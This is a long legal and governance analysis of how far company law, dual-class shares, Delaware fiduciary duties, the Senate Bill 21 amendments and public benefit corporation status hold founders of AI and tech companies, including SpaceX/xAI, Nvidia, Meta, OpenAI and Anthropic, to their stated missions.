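Some of the largest public investors objected to the terms before SpaceX listed. In May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City, who oversee public pension money, wrote to the company jointly with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. According to The Texas Lawbook, they criticised six features, including supervoting shares that never expire and the limits on removing Musk. The National Law Review reported that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned that investors would lose "seemingly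 all of the accountability mechanisms" of the past half-century. SpaceX listed in June anyway. Investors who disliked the terms could protect their money by not buying shares, but this would not reduce Musk's power over xAI.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

xAI once had a legal commitment that SpaceX lacks. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, on the basis of Nevada records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. Accounts conflict because the company did not announce the change, and some people went on calling it a benefit corporation long afterwards.

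The records are better evidence of the date than later descriptions. They also show that xAI had been a conventional company for well over a year when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so the purchase did not cause it to lose the status. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding purpose when xAI dropped its own legal commitment. The change shows that a company can rewrite its obligations without the public noticing, though it does not prove that xAI's conduct changed.

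### Nvidia, where the founder had less than 4%

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years, but he could not decide who sat on its board. All Nvidia shares carry equal votes, and he held less than 4% even though he was the largest individual shareholder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). In November 2026, the board had to decide what to do about him after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. KSL's *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* says that he admitted to an affair with a businesswoman suspected of spying for China.

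On 8 November Nvidia announced an investigation under a committee of independent directors, but said that the board had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to conduct the investigation. On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones became the first person to chair the board.

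These announcements do not make clear whether the directors forced Huang out or he chose to leave. Whitehead and Nash nevertheless treated the case as one of a board holding a chief executive to account, and credited Nvidia's equal votes. They published their article on 16 November, and the board took Huang back within a week.

Huang had said publicly that he would be honoured to return, and the board had replied that it did not intend to reinstate him. Jones repeated the board's position on a call with investors on 17 November. But Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply, and a petition for Huang's return attracted current and former staff, investors and Musk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump called for the reinstatement on Sunday 22 November. The board voted for it unanimously the next day.

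*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares were up roughly 34% by midday. Dan Ives, a financial analyst, said the board "knew it had no choice". Nvidia instead said that the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and that senior government officials had given them input on national security. Both accounts could be partly true. The directors may have received real reassurance from the government and also noticed how his absence was affecting the share price.

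Huang returned on somewhat different terms. Jones stayed on as chair, the investigation continued, and the board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer. These arrangements may constrain Huang more than anything that existed before November, if the directors enforce them. It is unclear whether they will, and *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the board's own independence is now in question.

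The case shows that a founder without a voting majority can be out of office within days, and can return without one if investors, staff and a president want it badly enough. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 followed a similar course. Neither case is much evidence of what a board would do to protect a social mission. Nvidia's directors were dealing with national security and their chief executive's candour, both of which could also damage the business. Such a board would have far less reason to act against a founder who neglected a promise to humanity while the share price rose.

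### Do unequal votes pay off?

Unequal voting rights have become common among newly listed companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies did. Whitehead and Nash put the figure at 36% for the first half of 2026 and call it a record. Ritter's figure for 2025 is higher, so the two counts probably cover different sets of companies.

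Investors in these companies have often done well. In Ritter's data, which go back to 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while shares in those with equal voting rights did 2.4 points worse. These returns are hard to reconcile with the view that supervoting shares simply let founders exploit investors.

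But the figures do not show that the voting rights caused the returns. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are desperate to buy, so the companies whose founders get them may have been the most promising to begin with. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that supporters say control lets leaders plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price. Three years is a short time to test that claim.

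Many institutional investors would accept unequal votes for a limited time. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, from the international investor network PRI, sets out a proposal to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or another period the board could justify. Shareholders made nearly the same request to Alphabet. The reasoning is that a founder's special insight is most valuable when a company is young, and that the founder's judgement may later fade while their control remains.

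Research gives this argument some support. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, the finance scholars Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tend to start out with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose this advantage roughly six to nine years after listing. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose unequal votes never expired were worth markedly less than those whose unequal votes had an end date.

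These results are compatible with Ritter's, since his three years fall within the period when unequal votes seem to do the least harm. They are also averages, and Alphabet and Meta have both prospered long past their seventh year as public companies. All of this research measures share value, which is a poor guide to whether a founder has kept a social promise, but the findings do give investors a reason to want control back eventually. If Google and Facebook (now Alphabet and Meta) had gone public with a seven-year limit, their founders' extra votes would have ended in 2011 and 2019. The same limit at SpaceX would let Musk keep his until 2033.

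## What duties does company law place on a controlling founder?

A founder who controls a company's votes still owes it fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors and officers to inform themselves before they act, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Zuckerberg and Musk owe both duties as directors and chief executives, and each has some further duties as a controlling shareholder.

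All of these duties are owed to the company and its shareholders, so they are easier to enforce against a founder who takes money from the company than against one who abandons its mission. The other shareholders have a reason to sue when a founder's taking leaves them poorer, but they may well become richer if the founder drops an expensive promise to humanity.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, when a shareholder challenges a board's decision, a Delaware court normally presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge will not ask whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest.

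The usual reasons for the business judgment rule are that judges know less about a business than its directors do, and that hindsight makes failed risks look reckless. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases, quotes a third reason from a federal judge's 1982 opinion. Investors can spread their money over many companies, so that large gains at some offset losses at others, and they may lose out if courts penalise boards for taking risks.

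In a conventional company, directors are supposed to aim at long-term value for shareholders. They can still pursue many social goals, because almost any public-spirited decision might eventually benefit the company by improving its reputation, recruitment or relations with regulators. Founders of AI companies have worried that shareholders could sue directors who put safety first. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls this fear "largely overstated", since directors need only a plausible link between safety and long-term value.

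But the rule protects neglect just as well. A board could defend holding back a new model for six months by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company, or defend releasing it at once by arguing that the company would otherwise lose its customers to a rival. A court would probably accept either explanation.

The rule can also protect a controlling owner with unusual views. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights for night games, allegedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, sued over the lost ticket sales. In 1968 an Illinois appeal court dismissed the case because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges added that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run.

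Directors have much less discretion once they decide to sell a company for cash. In 1986 Delaware's supreme court ruled against the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, for favouring one bidder partly because it promised to support the value of notes Revlon had issued. Shareholders who are about to be bought out have no long-term future in the company, so the directors had to get them the best price. The same rule would prevent the board of a conventional AI company from accepting a lower cash bid on the grounds that the bidder had a better safety record.

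### Ford and Craigslist

Two well-known cases show what happens when a founder openly puts a social aim ahead of shareholders. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, which had a surplus of about $112 million. He stopped its special dividends, planned a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the shares and were building a rival car company, sued.

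In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that its directors may not run it mainly to benefit others. The court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. But it also lifted a lower court's ban on a new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

Ford therefore got his plant, and more than half of the dividend went to him. He would probably have done better in court if he had simply argued that lower prices would sell more cars. He may also have had a less noble motive than the one he gave, since withholding dividends deprived the Dodges of money for their own factory. The decision does not bind Delaware courts, which very rarely order a company to pay a dividend.

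Delaware's Court of Chancery dealt with a similar clash in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned more than 70% of the classified advertising site and ran it largely as a free community service. eBay owned 28.4%, and in 2007 it launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster feared that eBay would one day take over Craigslist and change its culture, so they used their board seats to weaken eBay's position. They adopted a "poison pill" that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, issued new shares on terms that cut the stake to 24.9%, and staggered director elections so that eBay could no longer fill a seat on its own.

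Chancellor William Chandler struck down the poison pill and the share issue, but let the staggered elections stand. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot justify a poison pill by citing a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's economic value for stockholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge more or carry more advertising, and Newmark and Buckmaster could go on running the site much as before. They lost because they had used the company's powers against another shareholder and had candidly given a reason the law does not accept.

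A founder with good legal advice can avoid most of this trouble by describing the social aim as a long-term business strategy, or by choosing a legal form that lets directors openly pursue other aims, such as the public benefit corporation. The cases are of little help to anyone who wants to hold a founder to a mission. The plaintiffs were shareholders who complained of too much concern for the public, and neither decision would support a suit against a founder for neglecting it.

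### Deals between a founder and the company

Courts do not apply the business judgment rule when a controlling shareholder makes a deal with the company. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was such a deal, because Musk controlled both companies. If SpaceX paid too much, its other shareholders lost money to xAI's owners, including Musk. SpaceX is a Texas company, but Delaware's traditional test for such a deal is "entire fairness", which Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*, call an exacting inquiry. The controller normally has to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair.

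Controllers can avoid that test by making the deal resemble one between unrelated parties. A committee of independent directors can negotiate for the company, with the power to refuse, and the other shareholders can vote on the result. In 2014 Delaware's supreme court held in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* that the business judgment rule would apply if a controller buying out the other shareholders accepted both protections from the outset. In 2024 it confirmed in *In re Match Group* that controllers also needed both protections for other kinds of deal.

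### A controller's votes

Founders have much more freedom when they only vote. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a controlling shareholder can vote against a proposal, abstain or refuse to sell without triggering any fiduciary duty. Zuckerberg could therefore block a merger that would benefit every other Meta shareholder.

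Voting to change the company is different, as the investor Eddie Lampert found at Sears Hometown, a retailer he controlled but did not manage. The company had a loss-making chain of small-town stores and a discount chain that had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the small-town stores and keep the discount chain, and valued the plan at up to $9.58 per share. Lampert thought the plan would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws so that the board would have to approve a liquidation twice, thirty business days apart. He also removed the two committee members who seemed most determined to liquidate. After this ended the plan, he negotiated with the one remaining member and bought out the minority shareholders for a base price of $2.25 per share.

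Laster (2024), in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, held that a controlling shareholder who votes must not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. This duty is lighter than that of a director, who must actively promote the company's interests. Laster also required Lampert, the company's controlling shareholder, to show that he had a proper aim and had used reasonable means. He ruled that Lampert had met this test, finding that he had acted in good faith and was right to doubt the board committee's figures, and noting that he had the most to lose as a shareholder.

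Lampert had breached no duty by removing directors and stopping their plan, but he was liable for the unfair buyout that followed. Although he apparently believed the buyout was fair, Laster found the price too low and the bargaining inadequate, partly because Lampert's earlier intervention had weakened the committee's position. The minority won another $1.78 per share, or about $18.3 million.

Suppose the directors of an AI company wanted to delay releasing a dangerous model, and its founder replaced them so the release could go ahead. Under Laster's test, shareholders could win only if the founder had harmed the company or its minority shareholders, intentionally or through gross negligence. Danger to the public would matter only so far as it threatened the company. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not settle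 how strictly courts should review a controller who changes the company on a "clear day", when no dispute is under way.

### Delaware loosens its rules

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended its company law through Senate Bill 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many observers saw the bill as an effort to win back companies considering leaving the state after recent court decisions. The *Match Group* decision had caused particular concern, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

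| Question | Before Senate Bill 21 | After Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| What protects an ordinary deal with a controller? | Approval by both an independent committee and the other shareholders | Approval by either |
| What protects a buyout that takes the company private? | Approval by both | Approval by both |
| Who counts as a controller without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most directors? | Anyone who in practice controlled the company or the deal | Only someone with at least a third of the votes and managerial power that together amount to majority control |
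| Can a controller owe damages for carelessness? | Yes, in principle | No |
| Which internal records can a shareholder demand? | Sometimes emails as well as formal records | Mainly formal records, such as board minutes |

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the committee to have at least two members whom the board considers disinterested, and the power to reject the deal. If the committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court cannot block the deal or award damages against the controller for breach of fiduciary duty. A deal without either form of approval can still stand if it is fair.

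A genuinely independent committee may well secure better terms than a judge could years later, and the old rules gave lawyers a reason to challenge almost any deal with a controller. But where the founder's votes elect the directors, much depends on whether they are willing to refuse the founder. At a listed company, the new law makes directors' independence harder to dispute, because it presumes that a director who meets the stock exchange's independence test is disinterested unless the director is personally a party to the deal.

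Zuckerberg meets the new definition of a controller because he holds a majority of Meta's votes. Neither Page nor Brin has a third of Alphabet's votes, so they would count as controllers only if they had an agreement or understanding to act together. Altman has no large block of votes, so the rules for controllers would not apply to him, although he owes duties as a director and officer.

A shareholder of the energy company Clearway soon challenged the law. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an interest in an Idaho wind project, and argued that the legislature could not take away the courts' power to grant a remedy or do so retroactively. On 27 February 2026 Delaware's supreme court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions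 Providing Safe Harbors* that, in the court's view, the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and a shareholder has no vested right to the continuation of existing law. The new rules also cover older deals, except those shareholders had already challenged in court by 17 February 2025, according to Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*.

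### Musk's pay at Tesla

The best-known attempt to make a founder return money began before these changes. In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk, who runs the company, share options that could be worth about $56 billion if Tesla met ambitious targets. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued.

In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay plan, although he had only 21.9% of the votes. She attributed his control partly to his status as a "superstar CEO" and his close ties to the directors who were supposed to negotiate with him. Tesla's shareholders had approved the plan, but the company had not properly told them about those ties. Musk could not prove that the plan was fair, so McCormick cancelled it.

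Tesla then asked its shareholders to vote again, this time with access to McCormick's opinion. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* reports that most of the disinterested shares backed the plan in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her ruling because, in her view, Tesla could not raise a new shareholder vote as a defence after the trial.

On 19 December 2025 Delaware's supreme court restored Musk's 2018 pay plan in full. In *Current Month (December 2025)*, O'Connell (2025) reports that the justices had "varying views on the liability determination" but agreed that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy. Musk had met the targets, and the court could not return the parties to their 2018 positions. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) reports that Tornetta received $1 in nominal damages and that the court did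 not decide whether the plan was fair or whether the second vote had cured its defects.

The finding that Musk controlled Tesla survived (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery*, 2026), but he kept all of his stock options. A founder in his position would also have a much easier case today. With 21.9% of the votes, Musk would fall below Senate Bill 21's one-third threshold, so his influence over the directors would no longer be enough to make him a controller. Even in disputes about money, where fiduciary duties are strongest, a shareholder can prove a breach at trial and still recover almost nothing.

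### Moving to Texas or Nevada

Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in June 2024. Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025) attributes the move to McCormick's ruling. Changing a company's legal home does not move its operations, but it puts the duties of its directors and controlling shareholders under the new state's law.

Delaware law does little to stop a controlling founder from moving a company's incorporation to another state. Greg Maffei controlled the travel website TripAdvisor when its board decided to reincorporate it in Nevada. Minority shareholders argued that the move would benefit him and the directors personally by protecting them from lawsuits. In February 2025, Delaware's supreme court applied the business judgment rule in *Maffei v. Palkon*, because the move would not shield them from any existing or threatened lawsuit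 and any benefit was speculative.

In both Texas and Nevada, a plaintiff generally has to prove more than an unfair deal. Since May 2025, Texas law has required a shareholder of a listed company who sues a director to show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Nevada has a similar test for directors' personal liability. In 2025 it also limited a controlling shareholder's duty largely to not using undue influence to make directors or officers breach their own duties. A founder who, like Lampert, underpaid minority shareholders while sincerely believing the price was fair would have a good chance of keeping the money in either state.

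Tesla also followed SpaceX in 2025 by adopting the 3% ownership threshold that Texas permits for derivative suits. Tornetta's nine shares would have fallen far short of that threshold, and the public would not have learned what the trial revealed about how Tesla's board negotiated with Musk.

Leaving Delaware makes less difference to a company's mission, because Delaware's duties do little to protect it. A move could even help a founder who wants to put the mission first. Nevada law expressly allows directors to consider the interests of the community and of society, so Newmark and Buckmaster could have been more open about their aims there. But it does not require directors to consider those interests, so a founder who stopped caring about the mission could ignore them.

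### Must a founder consider harm to outsiders?

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that the directors' duty to shareholders should require them to consider any harm Meta does to the wider economy. He said most of Meta's outside shareholders are institutions with investments across that economy. If Meta raises its own profits by harming it, they may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on their Meta shares. On his argument, Zuckerberg would have a conflict of interest because most of his wealth is in Meta.

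McRitchie drew on internal documents that a whistleblower disclosed. According to his complaint, Meta's own research linked Instagram to worse body image among one in three teenage girls, and Zuckerberg refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced misinformation and violent content but also lowered engagement. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

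Laster accepted these allegations as true, as a judge must when ruling on a motion to dismiss, and dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to a company's shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a portfolio, employees or members of the public. Zuckerberg therefore had no duty to give up profits that Meta made at other people's expense.

Under this ruling, an executive at an AI company with a conventional charter has no general fiduciary duty to hold back a model that they expect to earn the company $1 billion and cost outsiders $4 billion, unless releasing it would also damage the company or break the law.

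McRitchie's argument would have let investors police harms that cross company boundaries, but it would also have made judges decide whether Meta was good for the economy, with no clear way to measure the answer. Laster thought company law was "the wrong tool for the job". Delaware competes with 49 other states for incorporations, and if it tried to regulate social harm through its company law, businesses that disagreed could leave. He noted that founders can choose a stricter standard for themselves. A charter could, for example, limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and a court could then declare acts outside that purpose void.

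Strine (2025), Delaware's former chief justice, also doubts that companies will restrain themselves. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, he rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else. Investors in tobacco, asbestos and opioids often got back more than they invested, even though the companies never paid for all the damage. He expects companies to use AI irresponsibly too unless governments constrain them.

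Laster stressed that under Delaware company law, directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it break the law for profit, even if the profit would exceed the fine. So once a law forbids a harm to outsiders that a founder could otherwise disregard, that harm becomes a matter of fiduciary duty.

### The duty to monitor

Directors also have to make some effort to find out whether their company is obeying the law. The Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company's illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's supreme court later confirmed that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems reported through it. The plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness. William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, warned that this was possibly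 the hardest claim in company law to win.

Recent cases have been somewhat more encouraging for plaintiffs when a company's product can kill. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had caused three deaths. Food safety was the company's most important legal risk, but its board had no committee or regular process for discussing it. The managers' compliance with food regulations did not excuse the board.

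Officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. In the 2023 *McDonald's* case, Laster let a claim proceed that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty usually covers only their own area of work, but a chief executive's area is the entire company. Altman therefore has this duty even though he controls few votes. Laster later noted in *McRitchie* that courts may apply the duty differently to officers and directors.

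Whether an AI safety failure would breach the duty depends mainly on what the law required and what the company's leaders knew. If a board considered the test results and lawfully released a model, but badly underestimated the danger, a court would almost certainly treat the release as a business risk that went wrong. Breaking a promise made on the company's website would not, by itself, change that conclusion.

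The claim would be stronger against a board that had never arranged to hear about dangerous incidents. An AI company could argue that, unlike the ice cream maker Blue Bell, it had no detailed safety regulations to follow. California weakened that argument in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. Directors who never asked whether their company was complying with that law would more closely resemble Blue Bell's directors.

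A chief executive would most clearly breach their duties by knowingly letting staff hide a reportable incident from the state. The business judgment rule would not protect the executive, however profitable the concealment was. But a shareholder would first have to find evidence of what the executive knew, and Senate Bill 21 has made internal emails harder to obtain.

When shareholders sue directors for breaching their duties to the company, any damages normally go to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety. The case was settled in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

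## Does public benefit corporation status hold a founder to the mission?

Public benefit corporation status allows a company's directors to put a mission ahead of profit, but it gives hardly anyone the power to make them do so. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware introduced the status in 2013, and for the next thirteen years its courts gave no direct guidance on the duties of these companies' directors.

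### What the statute asks of directors

*Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's company law, requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad effect, on people other than the shareholders. The statute's examples range from religion to technology.

The public benefit that a company names in its certificate of incorporation can be very broad. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's certificates and found that in 2021 the company promised to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. A judge would struggle to use either wording to decide whether Anthropic had released a model too early.

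The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this serves the shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, those interests count for their own sake, but the statute does not specify how much weight they must get. If releasing a model would earn an extra $1 billion and cost outsiders $4 billion, the board must take the $4 billion into account but may still decide to release the model.

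Under Section 365, directors satisfy their duties if their choice is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is much like the business judgment rule, except that the legislature has written it into the statute. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's intended beneficiary is humanity, so people cannot sue its board merely because they are among the intended beneficiaries.

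At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. In it, the board must give the objectives it set, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and its own assessment of whether the company met the objectives. A charter can require the company to publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but the statute requires neither. Shareholders get much more reliable information about profits, which an independent auditor has to check.

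These requirements bind the board, but the statute does not require a founder to balance competing interests when voting as a shareholder, for example to replace directors.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must own enough of the company. Alone or together, they need at least 2% of its shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a listed company worth *V*, the minimum holding is

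min(0.02 × *V*, $2 million)

The two amounts are equal when the company is worth $100 million. At any larger listed company, $2 million is enough.

Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake its shareholders need to qualify to sue. *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* (Machine Heart) reports that a $65 billion fundraising round had valued the company at $965 billion, so the 2% stake required before the listing was worth $19.3 billion. Only the largest backers could have reached that sum, and they had the most to gain from growth. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that the shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Since then, shareholders have been able to qualify with a combined $2 million of stock, or forty people with $50,000 each. SpaceX's 3% rule has no dollar alternative, so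 qualifying there takes a stake worth tens of billions.

The threshold for suing is based on shares, not votes, so Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1% of votes to block a suit. Holders of its non-voting shares can also qualify to sue. These holders are mainly strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably not qualify to sue. It holds a single share, which has no economic rights and which it cannot sell. That share is far less than 2% of the company and has no obvious market value, so the trust has to rely on its power over directors instead. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies because it owns 26% of OpenAI, but it can also simply replace the board. Until OpenAI lists its shares, its other investors need the full 2% to sue.

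The legislature tightened this rule in 2020. The older text, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), set the threshold only for derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf, and left unclear whether shareholders suing in their own names had to meet it. The current text covers every action to enforce the balancing duty. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions, including having owned shares when the board made the decision. A campaign group that wanted to challenge a future release at Anthropic would have to buy its $2 million of stock before the board decided on the release.

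### What a plaintiff would have to prove, and could win

A qualifying shareholder would still have to defeat the directors' protection by showing that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational.

Suppose Anthropic's board approved a model that later did great harm. If the directors had read the safety tests and discussed the danger to outsiders, their decision would almost certainly count as informed, even if they had badly misjudged the danger. If they had discussed only revenue, the decision would be easier to challenge. The lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise directors to inform themselves about all three interests and to record this in their minutes. This may make some boards think harder, but a board can do both without changing any decision.

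Conflicts of interest are hard to establish because, under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself create one. A director whose fortune depends on Anthropic's share price can therefore count as disinterested when deciding whether to release a profitable model. A stake in the other side of a deal, however, can create a conflict. Weiss notes reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman had interests, including Helion, a fusion energy firm he chaired at the time. But such a conflict affects a supply contract more than a safety decision, and the other directors can decide without him.

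That leaves irrationality. In July 2026 a Delaware judge read the phrase "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" as a reference to corporate waste, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). Waste usually means giving away the company's assets for practically nothing. A release that earned the company $1 billion would hardly qualify, however much it harmed everyone else.

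Even a plaintiff who proved a breach would probably win no money. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director's failure to balance the required interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. There may also be no loss to recover, because damages in a derivative suit go to the company, and a company that neglected its mission to earn more has gained money.

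Plaintiffs could more realistically hope for a court order. A judge could declare that the board had failed in its duty, or halt a decision until the directors had considered all three interests. The directors could then consider them and make the same decision again. The suit might still be worth bringing for the internal documents it could reveal, if it survived long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

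### The first ruling

In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and risked breaching the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, which already owned about 25% of the shares, offered new financing that could raise their stake to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued the committee, arguing that it had not searched the market properly.

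If MPower had been a conventional company, the rule from the Revlon case would have required its directors to seek the best price when selling control. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must still balance all three interests. He did not decide whether courts should review such sales more strictly than other decisions. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent, and they challenged only its efforts to serve shareholders' financial interests, not how it had balanced the three interests. Cook therefore dismissed the case under section 365. The law firm Akerman notes that he repeatedly criticised the plaintiffs for not obtaining the company's internal records before they sued.

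No Delaware court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a board in a reported decision. Weiss, writing before the MPower ruling, noted that there were no reports of anyone trying. The MPower plaintiffs are hardly an exception, since they complained that the directors had done too little for shareholders. It is still unknown how a court would treat a shareholder who claimed that a board had done too little for the public.

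### How a company leaves the status

A public benefit corporation can become a conventional company by amending its certificate of incorporation. The board proposes the amendment and the shareholders vote on it. Until 2020, section 363 required a two-thirds vote to convert or to change the named benefit. The section now only bars a nonprofit without shareholders from merging with a public benefit corporation, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies.

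| Question | Before the 2020 amendments | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What shareholder vote does a company need to leave the status? | Two-thirds | A majority, unless its charter requires more |
| Which suits does the ownership threshold cover? | Derivative suits | All suits to enforce the balancing duty |
| Can a failure to balance count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict? | Possibly, unless the charter ruled it out | Only if the charter says so |

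Adopting the status had also required a two-thirds vote, and the amendments eased that requirement too. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as a conventional corporation in 2013, became a public benefit corporation in 2021.

For a founder with most of the votes, the difference between a majority and two-thirds can be decisive. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough on its own under the current default of a majority. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed another 16.6% of the total, or about a third of everyone else's votes. A founder with Musk's 82.4% would have met even the two-thirds requirement alone.

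The board still has to propose dropping the status, and the directors' duty to balance applies to that proposal too. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the mission guardians have some influence over the decision because they have a say in who sits on the board. But where a founder can replace the directors at will, as at Meta, the status would last only as long as the founder wanted it. Other shareholders would have little reason to resist, since dropping it might well raise their returns. A listed company would have to put the proposal to a shareholder vote, so it could not drop the status as quietly as xAI dropped Nevada's version.

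### A veneer, or cover for willing directors?

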